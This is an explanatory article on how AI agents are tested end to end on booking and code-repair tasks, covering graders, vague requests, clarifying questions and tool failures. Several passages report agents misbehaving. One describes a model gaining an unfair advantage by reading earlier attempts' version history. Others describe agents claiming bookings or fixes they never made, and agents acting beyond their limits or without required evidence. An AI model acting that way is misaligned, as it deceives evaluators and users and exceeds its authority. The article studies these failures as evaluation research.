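# Testing AI agents end to end on loosely specified tasks such as booking travel or repairing code

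## What the tests are and how one is run

An end-to-end test of an AI agent gives the agent a whole task in ordinary language, along with tools for doing it, and then checks what the agent produced. An *agent* here is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Developers run these tests before releasing an agent, and researchers collect them into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare systems. Travel booking and software repair are two well-studied kinds of task.

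In one test from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer asks an airline to change her flight, but she has a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow her to change. The agent has to refuse and propose canceling the booking and making a new one, which the rules allow.

The other request is a bug report. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses real reports from GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. A model receives the text of a report, which averages 195 words, and a codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code to fix the problem.

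Neither of these jobs has a single right answer, as a multiple-choice question does, so they are harder to mark. The airline agent may look up the reservation before or after it asks about dates, and may ask the customer one question or five. Unless the test writer has specified the customer's wishes in advance, several different flights would suit her. The programmer who originally fixed the bug may have changed a condition in one function, while the agent adds a check in another, and both repairs may be sound. A grader that compared the agent's work word for word with a stored answer would fail a lot of good work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to what agents produce, since free text, code and edited files each need a specially designed method of verification.

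### The comparison with software testing

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a software test as running a system under chosen conditions and comparing what happens with an expected outcome. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether the observed result is acceptable, and it can be wrong. For an agent, the oracle must cover more than usual because the result may include a long sequence of actions and their effects on other systems.

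Software engineers test at several levels, and *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to agents. Its example is a user who wants to know what is on in Munich next week. A *unit test* checks one part by itself, here by calling the event-search tool directly and checking that the results are sensible. An *integration test* checks whether the parts work together, for instance whether the agent calls that tool with the right city and dates. Because a language model's output varies, Kohl and colleagues often replace the model with a scripted stand-in at this level. This makes the test repeatable, but it no longer tests the model's own choices. An *acceptance test* sends the user's sentence to the complete system and checks what the user gets.

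When testing the language model itself, the natural unit test is a single function call, which checks whether the model, given a request and a list of functions, produces the right call with the right arguments. Yao and colleagues point to a family of benchmarks developed for this purpose, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Kohl and colleagues would classify the same check as an integration test, because it joins the agent's core to a tool. Under either label, the check covers little of the job, since a correct flight search doesn't show that the customer will end up on the right plane.

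Strictly, a test of a whole agent is an acceptance test or end-to-end test. Of the three levels, it is the closest to what a user cares about, but it is slow and costly and reveals little about why an agent failed. Kohl and colleagues note that when an agent fails to book a flight and a hotel, the cause may be wrong credentials or an overbooked flight, and lower-level tests are needed to find out which.

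*Stress test* is a looser term that describes the conditions of the test. An end-to-end test gradually becomes a stress test as its author adds steps, withholds information or lets tools fail. Adding steps can make a test much harder on its own. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and a single uncorrected mistake makes the job fail. It would finish a 20-step job about 67% of the time and a 50-step job about 36% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, which makes these estimates too low, but they also build on mistakes they haven't caught, which can make them too high. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes standard benchmarks as having 10 to 20 steps and reliable tools. Its own harder variants run past 50 steps, or add service errors, partial outputs and formatting errors to what the tools return.

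Missing information adds steps, since the agent has to notice the gap and fill it by asking a question or searching. Broken tools are worse, because they can give the agent false information. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faults such as timeouts, week-old data and tampered tool descriptions. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. In most of the failures, the agent accepted a wrong tool output and confidently carried on. Some test environments need no artificial faults. MCP-Atlas, cited in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), connects agents to live tool servers with real limits on how often anyone may call them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites evidence that success drops when evaluators merely repeat the same tasks, and also when they inject faults, so a single run with working tools gives a favourable score.

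### One run, from set-up to grade

The program that runs a test is called the *evaluation harness*. It first builds the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on. For the flight request, this is a booking database with tools for reading and changing it. For the bug report, it is a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, that holds the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) explains that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. It also reports that in some internal tests Claude, the company's model, gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

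The harness then starts the agent, which consists of a model and a *scaffold*. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools and instructions, passes each tool result back to it, and determines when to stop. An agent's score depends on both, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents write graders for other agents' work and scored them on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfection 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in a general-purpose scaffold and 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 in the general-purpose scaffold and 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The scaffolds also ran with different reasoning settings, so their code may not account for the whole difference.

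A *trial* is one attempt by one agent at one task. In the flight case, the agent might read the customer's message, ask for her reservation number, and look up the booking. It finds a basic economy fare, checks the airline's rules, explains that it cannot change the flight, and offers to cancel and rebook. The customer agrees, so the agent cancels the booking, searches for flights, shows her the options, and books the one she picks. The customer is usually a *simulated user*, a second language model with private instructions about what the customer wants. The harness records all messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning in a *transcript*.

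The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The distinction between transcript and outcome is probably the most useful one in the subject. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's last message reads "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, and the message may be false. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes what agents do after a tool call has failed: some repeat the call over and over, some drift away from the original goal, and some assert a specific result they never obtained, which a grader that read only the closing message would pass.

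The *grader* decides whether, or how well, the trial succeeded. It comes in three kinds, which many tests combine.

- **Code.** A script looks for the new reservation in the database, or runs a set of tests on the repaired program. Such graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to fail good work that takes a form their author did not foresee.
- **A model.** A *model judge* is a language model that reads the transcript or the finished work against written criteria. It copes with open-ended work, at the price of verdicts that can change from one reading to the next, so somebody has to check it against human graders.
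- **A person.** Experts supply the judgments against which developers calibrate model judges. They are slow and expensive, and most tests can afford them only for samples.

A model judge's reliability depends on the question. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two model judges sorted agents' behaviour into types and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On the simpler question of whether the agent's answer matched the known truth, their kappa was 0.91.

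Test authors must also choose what to grade. Anthropic advises against requiring particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. But checking only the final result can miss a broken rule. In the airline case, an agent that cancels a ticket without the customer's consent has broken the rules even if it leaves the database exactly as it should be.

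### When a grade is right

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for software repair that applies equally well to bookings. A task is valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A grader can miss this standard by failing work that meets the request (*false rejection*) or by passing work that does not (*false acceptance*).

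Both happen in respectable benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. The score was 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and put the model in a less restrictive scaffold. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite error in τ-bench, where an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. Dan and colleagues describe a code repair task whose tests checked only the error handling of a new cache, a store for recently used data, so a cache that never returned anything passed. They repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in the benchmark they were revising.

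One way to check a grader is to give it work of known quality. A *reference solution*, a known correct piece of work, should pass, and an empty submission should fail. Dan and colleagues confirmed both for all 642 tasks that they kept. But a grader can meet both conditions and still reject every correct solution except the reference, or accept work that is nearly right. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, adds alternative solutions where a task has several valid ones, and its graders accepted all 85 of them. *Veritas* (2026) adds near-misses, such as work with one required step left out. On a benchmark that includes airline tasks, the official grader rejected every near-miss on 89 tasks, but on 33 others it rejected the empty run and accepted at least one near-miss.

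False rejection may be harder to avoid than false acceptance, at least when a language model writes the grader. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the graders correctly failed between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but correctly passed only between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. One grader for a credit-card task left a harmless look-up off its list of permitted tools, although the task allowed it, and failed all nine valid solutions it checked. A low rate of false acceptance is little evidence by itself that a grader is good, because a grader that fails every solution never accepts a bad one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to suspect the task before the model when a strong model fails every one of many trials.

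### Where the tests came from

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) built an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products. A program scored each purchase by its type, attributes, options and price, so an agent sent to buy a red shirt could earn full marks with a different red shirt from the one the instruction's author had in mind. The best model succeeded 29% of the time and human experts 59%. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supplied working copies of several kinds of website and 812 tasks. Many earlier tests had compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, but WebArena checked results, such as whether an order had gone through. A GPT-4 agent succeeded 14.41% of the time and people 78.24%. SWE-bench introduced repository repair the same year, when the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the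 fixed right answer with a list of constraints on an itinerary, and GPT-4 met all of them 0.6% of the time. τ-bench, also from 2024, added a customer who replies to the agent. These scores are out of date. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which appeared in October 2026.

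## What the request leaves out

A request in ordinary words rarely contains everything the job requires. A customer who wants to change her flight may not mention her payment card or favourite seat, and a bug report seldom explains how the project names its functions. Such a request is *underspecified*, meaning it omits information needed to determine what counts as success. How an agent should handle a gap depends on where the missing information can be found, if anywhere.

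### Three kinds of gap

The agent can find some of the missing details in its environment. The airline's database may already contain the customer's payment card, and the existing code in a repository shows whether its programmers write `get_user` or `getUser`. The agent should look these details up, because asking about them wastes the user's time.

Only the user knows some other details, so the agent should ask about them. A booking database has no record of whether a first-time customer prefers the aisle or the window. A user may report that a program crashes on an empty date field without mentioning whether the program should skip that record or reject the whole file.

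Some details have no single right answer. Two flights may suit the customer equally well, and two repairs of a bug may both be sound. The agent should pick one and continue.

The choice of grader depends on where, if anywhere, the agent can find the missing detail. When the detail is in the environment, a script can compare the agent's result with the one right value, which exists before the trial starts. A script also works for details that only the user knows, if the test includes someone who can answer, usually a simulated user. Without one, the agent can only guess, and the grade partly measures luck. Even with one, the agent may make the correct booking by guessing, so the transcript has to be read to find out whether it asked. When neither the environment nor the user settles a detail, the grader has to accept any result that meets stated conditions, such as a list of constraints on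 the trip or tests of what the repaired program does. If nobody can write the conditions as code, a person or a model judge has to apply a rubric.

The same detail can be available in the environment in one test and known only to the user in another. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated phone and a log of 3,051 things its owner had done on it. In one example, a traveller has mostly flown in window seats but has consistently chosen the aisle in recent months, so the agent should book the aisle without asking. In *CRAB-Bench* (2026), a test of trip booking, by contrast, only the simulated user has the tool that lists payment cards, so the agent has to ask.

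### A loose request and a definite grader

A grader has to pass or fail the agent's work even when the request was vague, and it may apply a standard that the agent had no way to learn. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If the instructions for a task don't say where to save a script, but the tests check only one location, an agent can write a good script and still fail. Some hidden tests for code repairs likewise check for behaviour that the bug report never mentioned.

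Many test builders want ambiguity removed. Anthropic's rule is that two experts, judging independently, should agree on whether a piece of work passes, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Otherwise, ambiguity "becomes noise in metrics". SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue selection from SWE-bench, excludes issues that human reviewers found to be underspecified or to have invalid tests.

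The argument for keeping ambiguity in test tasks is that real requests are ambiguous. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. An agent that does well on complete requests may do badly on incomplete ones, and a benchmark can reveal this only if it includes incomplete requests.

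The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic warns against an unclear standard, while Liu and colleagues want an unclear request. A test author can keep the standard clear by writing a complete task and then hiding part of it from the agent. The author gives the hidden part to a simulated user or leaves it somewhere in the environment, and the grader works from the complete version. τ-bench does this, with one permitted outcome for each customer. So do the travel tasks in *AcCoRD* (2026), where exactly one option in each pool of flights or hotels meets all the user's preferences.

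A test can hide details of a fixed goal or leave the goal itself open. If the request is to plan a pleasant weekend in Lisbon, even the test's author has no single right answer, so the grader has to judge a wide range of plans. Hiding details allows exact scoring, but it only tests whether an agent can recover a specification that somebody has already written. Open goals resemble more of the work that people actually give agents, though the grades are less certain. Nearly all the experiments on missing information hide details, so we can learn little from them about open goals.

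### What happens when details disappear

In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 500 well-specified issues in SWE-bench Verified as short, vague summaries, removing code snippets and error messages in particular. Agents worked in three settings. In *Full*, they saw the original issue. In *Hidden*, they saw the summary and had nobody to ask. In *Interaction*, they saw the summary and had to question a simulated user, who had the original issue and knew which files needed changing.

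All six models resolved more issues when they could question the user, with relative gains of up to 74% over the Hidden setting. Even then, the best model resolved only about 46% of the issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered up to 80% of their performance in the Full setting, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

The models asked questions because the instructions required them to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional and gave each agent either the original issue or the summary at random. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the complete issues. When the prompt called questions critical to success, it failed to ask on only 18% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B, under the strongest prompt, asked questions on 93%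 of the complete issues. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking would have been counted as not asking. The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete bug reports, which tend to contain some code or an error message.

Deleting words from a request can turn it into a different request instead of leaving a gap. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which is still complete. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, therefore tested each shortened task by running agents on it. To choose what to remove, they had a language model divide the request into pieces and score each from 0 to 1 on how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces with the highest value of criticality × (1 − guessability) were the best candidates for removal. The researchers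 called a variant *outcome-critical* if every trial failed, *divergent* if some trials succeeded but they ended in different states, and *benign* if agents reliably succeeded. They discarded variants that had become new tasks and kept 285 from three benchmarks of long tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the MCP-Atlas variants at least once in three trials, compared with 100% of the original tasks. With a tool for asking the user, it solved 78%. The design partly explains the drop, since Pu and colleagues chose tasks that strong models could already solve and made half of the variants outcome-critical. The improvement from asking is more informative. GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% on variants from SWE-Bench Pro, a code repair benchmark, when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tool in only 11% of trials and stayed at 79%.

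Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared the effects of different gaps in task instructions. They adapted 48 base tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote six underspecified variants of each. Each variant made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each run in four scaffolds, attempted every base task and variant three times, making 20,160 runs in total. *Completion* meant producing the required result by the required steps, *compliance* meant following the rules of the fully specified task, and success required both.

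| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the request lacked a clear goal. When it lacked constraints, they finished as often as they did with the full request but broke the rules, which a grader that checked only completion would have missed. The 0% in the last row probably reflects the damage done by a forgotten instruction more than the agents' judgment, because the grader enforced prohibitions that the request no longer contained, and an agent with no hint of a rule has little reason to ask about it.

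The two studies differ on whether ambiguous information is worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" could be especially hard, because agents confidently assumed the wrong thing, whereas a complete gap might prompt a question. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three categories (goal, context and constraints). But nobody answered questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. On that estimate, success with a missing goal rises to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous one. Missing context and missing constraints still lower success more than ambiguous ones do. The estimate is generous, since it assumes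 that one question recovers all the missing information.

Travel tasks are also difficult because people often hint at what they want. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has agents choose flights, hotels and other bookings for a simulated user who at first gives only the outline of a trip. The user hints at a preference when the agent asks a relevant question, or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that she keeps her schedule packed. For each part of the trip, the best option scores 1 point, another option that meets all the user's preferences scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0.

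GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33, and no model uncovered more than about 26% of the preferences by asking. When Qian and colleagues let agents offer several options and scored only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, but the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. The higher score evidently came from making more guesses. A grader that accepts a list of suggestions can't distinguish an agent that understands the traveller from one that offers many different options.

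Asking also fails when the user doesn't know the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The project's logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the code, the records or a trial run. The opening instruction covered at most two of them.

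On the first submission, the eight strongest models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the complete one. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. Because a submission had to meet all five requirements to succeed, this drop is steeper than the drop in the average share of requirements that GPT-5.6-Sol met, which fell from 88.8% to 48.8%. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent ran a replay whose output showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

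### Scoring the questions

A test that scores only the final result doesn't show whether an agent asked sensible questions. Ning and colleagues therefore labelled every missing detail in their 130 phone tasks as either recoverable from the owner's history or available only from the owner. These labels let them calculate *recall*, the share of owner-only details that the agent asked for, and *precision*, the share of its requests that covered an owner-only detail it hadn't already asked for. Repeated questions and questions about things already in the history lower precision.

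Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right on only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for only 44.2% of the information it needed to request (recall), and 65.8% of its requests were necessary (precision). Some agents noticed a gap and guessed, while others never noticed it. One agent, asked to book a round trip but given no dates, left the app's pre-filled dates in place. Where possible, the researchers had chosen correct values that differed from such defaults, so that an agent that accepted the defaults would fail.

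Ning and colleagues also tried telling agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting work. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's success from 39.2% to 53.8% and its recall from 25.7% to 85.0%, but lowered its precision from 60.4% to 42.5%. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines recall and precision in a single score, Ask-F1. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Calculated from Ning and colleagues' figures, Claude Sonnet 5's F1 score rises from about 36 to 57, so by this measure the gain in recall outweighed the additional unnecessary questions.

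Whether a user would agree depends on how much of a burden the questions are. HiL-Bench gives the example of an agent that asks fifty questions per task and so takes longer than a person doing the work. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and loss of trust as drawbacks of asking, and they measure the performance gained per question. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, but 124 when told that the user was a busy executive, and its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 points to 16.7.

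The content of a question matters as well. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that users can better answer questions about behaviour they can observe than about a program's internal state. Surplus questions also filled the agent's context with irrelevant material. The Claude Sonnet models in Ambig-SWE avoided this by exploring the code first and asking only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of information. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes tasks where the agent should report that the job is impossible or seek approval before acting. The best system succeeded on 48.6% of the benchmark's 516 tasks.

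A silent wrong assumption can do much more harm than a needless question. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for such assumptions systematically with *INTENTEST*, a testing method since renamed TAI3. For each setting that a tool accepts, they listed valid values, invalid values and ways of leaving the value unclear. They wrote an everyday request for each case, then reworded it without changing its meaning until the agent made a mistake or the attempts ran out. In one example, a user wanted a smart lock to admit a guest "tomorrow" but gave no hours, and the agent granted access for the whole day. In another, the user wanted weekly access, which the lock didn't support, and the agent granted permanent access.

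Across 80 tools, the method exposed at least one error by GPT-4o-mini in 57% to 74% of the categories of underspecified request, depending on the field. These are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the method tries several wordings designed to cause errors, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on running and deploying software. In 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, the agent crossed at least one limit on what it should have done. Agents were barely more reluctant to act when given cues about how much damage an action could do. Ask-F1 can't reflect differences in potential damage, since it gives a missed question about a seat the same weight as one about which server to delete.

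### Whether newer models ask more wisely

Claude models have improved somewhat at deciding whether to ask. In Ambig-SWE's optional-question experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 decided correctly 74% of the time under the neutral prompt, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With the best prompt for each, the figures were 89% and 84%. But Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at repairing code, never asked. The later models in Pu and colleagues' study also differed widely. On the SWE-Bench Pro variants, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

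The 2026 models still ask too little by default. Tasks in iPrefBench had an average of 0.89 details that only the owner could supply, but agents asked the owner only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. Being better at fully specified tasks doesn't seem to help much with underspecified ones. Of the five models in AM-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success on fully specified tasks but came fourth and fifth on underspecified ones. The choice of scaffold affected how often agents asked more than the choice of model did. With the NullClaw scaffold, agents asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

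Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask. HiL-Bench reports that reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved a 32-billion-parameter model's judgment of when it needed help. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another training method. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they chose correctly, so a high rate of asking is weak evidence that an agent knows when to ask.

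## How an agent plans, chooses tools and recovers from errors

Once an agent has worked out what the user wants, it does the job in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. Before each step, the model reads the request and everything its tools have returned so far. It can base the step only on this record and what it learned in training.

### A repository repair

Suppose a user reports that a program for importing customer records crashes when a date field is empty, and asks for the program to skip those records. A capable agent might take these steps.

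1. It writes a small file with one empty date, runs the importer on it and sees the crash. The error message names a function, `parse_date`.
2. It searches the repository for that name and finds the function, along with four other places that use it.
3. It edits `parse_date` to return an empty value instead of raising an error. The small file now imports without a crash.
4. It runs the project's own tests, and two of them fail, because the billing code relied on the error to catch invoices with no date.
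5. It restores `parse_date` and puts the check in the importer, which now skips the record. It runs the small file and the project's tests again, everything passes, and it submits the change.

The first edit fixed the reported crash but broke the billing code. The agent noticed this only because it ran tests it hadn't written.

Real runs vary a good deal around this pattern. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,000 repairs by six models from late 2025, in a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5.2 made about 20 model calls per issue and created a new test file for 2.4% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking made about 47 calls per issue and created a new test file for 97.6%. The agents used these files more to inspect values than to test whether the code behaved correctly. Across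 the five models that wrote enough test files to compare, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which raise an error unless a stated condition holds.

### A flight and a hotel

A customer asks for a round trip to Denver and a hotel for two nights. She has to land by noon on Tuesday, wants to stay within a mile of the convention centre and can spend $600.

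1. The agent searches for flights. The cheapest, at $160, lands at 12:50, which is too late. Two others land in time, at $210 and $270.
2. It finds two hotels within a mile, at $370 and $310 for the stay. The dearer one is next door to the venue, so the agent plans on that hotel and the $210 flight, for a total of $580.
3. It tries to buy the flight, and the airline's system replies that the fare has sold out.
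4. It searches again. The $270 flight is still available, but with the $370 hotel the trip would cost $640. The agent switches to the $310 hotel as well, which brings the total back to $580.
5. It buys the flight and then the hotel, reads both reservations back from the database, and sends the customer an itinerary that matches them.

An agent that simply booked the next flight would have exceeded the budget, and one that had already paid for a non-refundable room at the more expensive hotel could not have stayed within it.

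Test authors deliberately build traps into tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rail-booking task in which a traveller needs an outbound train, a hotel and a new return journey, because a timetable change has left her four minutes to change trains on the way home. The cheapest outbound train has an 8-minute connection where the rules require 12, and one tempting first-class fare breaks her employer's travel policy. The reference solution takes 11 to 13 tool calls. The researchers also scripted seven wrong solutions, such as always taking the first option in a list, to check that the grader catches each one.

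### The ways a run goes wrong

Researchers have not settled on one list of failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of the subject, reports seven types from an earlier study, ToolScan, including wrong argument values, repeated calls and calls to functions that don't exist. *ToolMATH* (2026) adds a type in which the agent keeps reasoning without taking in a tool's result. One failed run may have several labels in *ToolMATH* but only one in other studies, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. The table applies the most common types to the two traces.

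| Failure | In the repair | In the booking | How a test can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting too early | Editing before reproducing the crash | Paying for the hotel before securing a flight | Order of calls in the transcript |
| Wrong tool | Reading files one by one instead of searching | Cancelling a reservation instead of changing it | Tool names in the transcript |
| Wrong arguments | Running another package's tests | Booking the right flight on the wrong date | Call arguments, or the final database |
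| Ignored result | Submitting although two tests failed | Budgeting with the sold-out fare | A planted value that the answer should reflect |
| Repeated action | Rerunning a failing command unchanged | Paying twice | A count of calls or reservations |
| Early claim of success | Reporting a fix without running it | Sending an itinerary for a flight that nobody booked | Final message compared with the outcome |

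### Planning

A plan has to cover what the agent must find out before each action, and which actions depend on the results of others. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested this with SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in fields such as customer service and healthcare operations. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. Before issuing the refund, it must establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that the rules allow a refund and what the amount is. A script checks the transcript and fails the agent if it acted without each of these facts, even if the refund was correct. Reading the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts are equal.

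Agents were much better at judging an action than at preparing one. In 86 of the cases, the agent only had to say whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code got 97.7% of them right. When it had to collect the evidence and carry out a single action itself, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. These were two different sets of cases, but the gap remained when Lin and colleagues gave three combinations of model and scaffold the same cases in both forms. All three judged at least 95% of the cases correctly but carried out the action successfully in at most 52%.

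Agents mostly went wrong by acting before they had all the evidence. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold, they did this in 37.0% to 66.9% of their attempts at a single action. When they had complete evidence, nine of the ten combinations got the action right at least 93% of the time. This accuracy is somewhat inflated, since the runs in which an agent collected all the evidence were probably easier.

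Some cases required no action, but the agent still had to investigate far enough to establish why. Agents stopped too soon in 21.7% to 62.9% of these runs. A grader that checked only the final state would have passed those agents, just as τ-bench's grader passed an agent that did nothing.

Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three agents acted anyway in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have supplied the record. This suggests that they looked for the record and went ahead without it, although some of those calls may have come after the action.

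### Choosing a tool and using its result

Before each step, an agent has to decide whether it needs a tool, which one, and with what arguments. After calling a tool, it has to use the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when they need a tool and whether they use what it returns, with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of the questions, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns an invented value that differs from the one the model probably remembers. If the answer contains the remembered value, the agent didn't rely on the tool. The other 250 questions come with the same tools but don't require them.

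A script and two model judges labelled each answer, and the majority label was final. *Tool-skip* means the agent made no valid tool call. *Result-ignore* means it made the call but didn't use the result, and *output-fabrication* means it made the call and added invented data. *Unnecessary tool use* applies to the 250 control questions. Soni ranked 19 models, and these five show the range.

| Model | Correct tool use | Tool-skip | Result-ignore | Output-fabrication | Unnecessary tool use |
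|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the most common failure on questions that needed a tool was not calling it. Outright invention was rare. The two Llama models called tools on most of the questions that needed none, and Llama-3.1-70B did so far more often than Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size. An agent that skips tools may need clearer instructions about when to call them, but such instructions would not help an agent that calls tools constantly and then ignores the results.

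Each ToolFailBench task is a single question, so the benchmark doesn't test repeated actions or changes of plan. Its scoring also treats the tool's output as correct, so a model that rejects a surprising figure and answers from memory is marked as failing, even though such caution would sometimes be wise.

### Changing the plan

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. In each task, a tool returns a wrong or unusable result at a known point. The fault is either explicit, such as an error message, or implicit, such as a negative stock count in a reply that otherwise looks normal. It is also either temporary, so a second call works, or permanent, so the agent has to find another route or, if none exists, stop. The sold-out fare to Denver is an explicit, permanent fault.

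With a prompt that warned them about tool failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of explicit temporary faults but only 38% of explicit permanent ones. For implicit faults, where a tool's reply looks normal but is wrong, the rates were about 28% and 18%. The models were evidently best at trying again, worse at finding another way to do the task, and worst at noticing wrong replies.

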